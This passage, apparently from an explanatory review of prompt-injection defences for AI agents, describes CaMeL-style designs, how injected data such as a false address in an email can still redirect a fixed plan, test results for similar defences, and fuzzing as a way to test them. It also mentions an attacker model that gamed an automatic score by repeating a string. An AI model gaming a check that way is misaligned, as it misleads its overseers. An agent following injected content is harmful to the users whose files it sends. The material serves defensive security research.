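Checking results still takes some human work. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker that learned to score highly against one defence by repeating a string many times, which proved nothing about the defence. They checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases. In the contest, people settled appeals when the automatic check had gone wrong.

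### Defences that restrict what the agent can do

All these attackers look for words that a model will misjudge, but some defences are meant to hold even if the model misjudges everything it reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains the best-known one, CaMeL, which divides the agent between two models. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets which tools the agent will use and in what order. A quarantined model extracts data from outside content but can't change the program.

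If the user asks for a summary of the week's mail, the program fetches the messages, has the quarantined model summarise them and displays the result. It contains no step for sending anything, so an injection may spoil the summary but can't make the agent forward an attachment. This is true however good the attacker is, and failed injections would add nothing to the argument. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar defences out of their search because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios.

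However, according to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the guarantee holds only if the quarantined model controls no part of the sequence of actions. That rules out a request such as "do what my manager's email asks", because the agent can't plan the actions before it has read the email. If a developer makes such requests work by letting the quarantined model choose the next step, the guarantee no longer holds. Nasr and colleagues suggest testing these defences on tasks where the plan depends on outside data.

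Even when an agent's actions are fixed in advance, an attacker may be able to change the data they use. For example, if a user asks the agent to send a contract to the address in Anna's latest email, and an attacker has put a false address in that email, the program follows its plan exactly and sends the contract to the attacker. CaMeL handles this with labels that record where each piece of data came from and policies on what the agent may do with it. A policy could require the user's approval before the agent sends a file to an address it found in an email. The protection therefore depends on how well the policies are written.

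A developer who builds a defence in the style of CaMeL can't assume that it has CaMeL's guarantee. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version, a gate that checks commands against a policy derived from the user's request, and an adaptation of Progent, which limits what an agent's tools may do. Each defence ran on five models with 200 combinations of attack and task. In nine of the ten comparisons, the defended agent's confidence interval overlapped with the undefended agent's. *INFUSE* limits this finding to its own adaptations, and 200 cases could miss a modest improvement.

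*CARI* (2026) lists several other designs, which need their own checks because they depend on different assumptions. FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity attach security labels to data as it moves through the agent, so a missing label would defeat them. IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions in separate compartments, so a leak between compartments would defeat it.

To test such a defence, the developer can assume that the attacker already controls the quarantined model's output. They replace that model with a small program that returns whatever they choose, including false addresses, commands and malformed data, and check that the agent never takes a forbidden action. This requires no persuasive writing or attacker model. It is close to ordinary fuzzing, since the interpreter and policies are conventional code.

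Fuzzing can show that the code breaks a policy, but not that the policy is wrong. A person has to read the policies and look for ways around them. For example, a rule that lets the email agent send files to anyone in the user's contacts is safe only if an incoming email can't add a contact.
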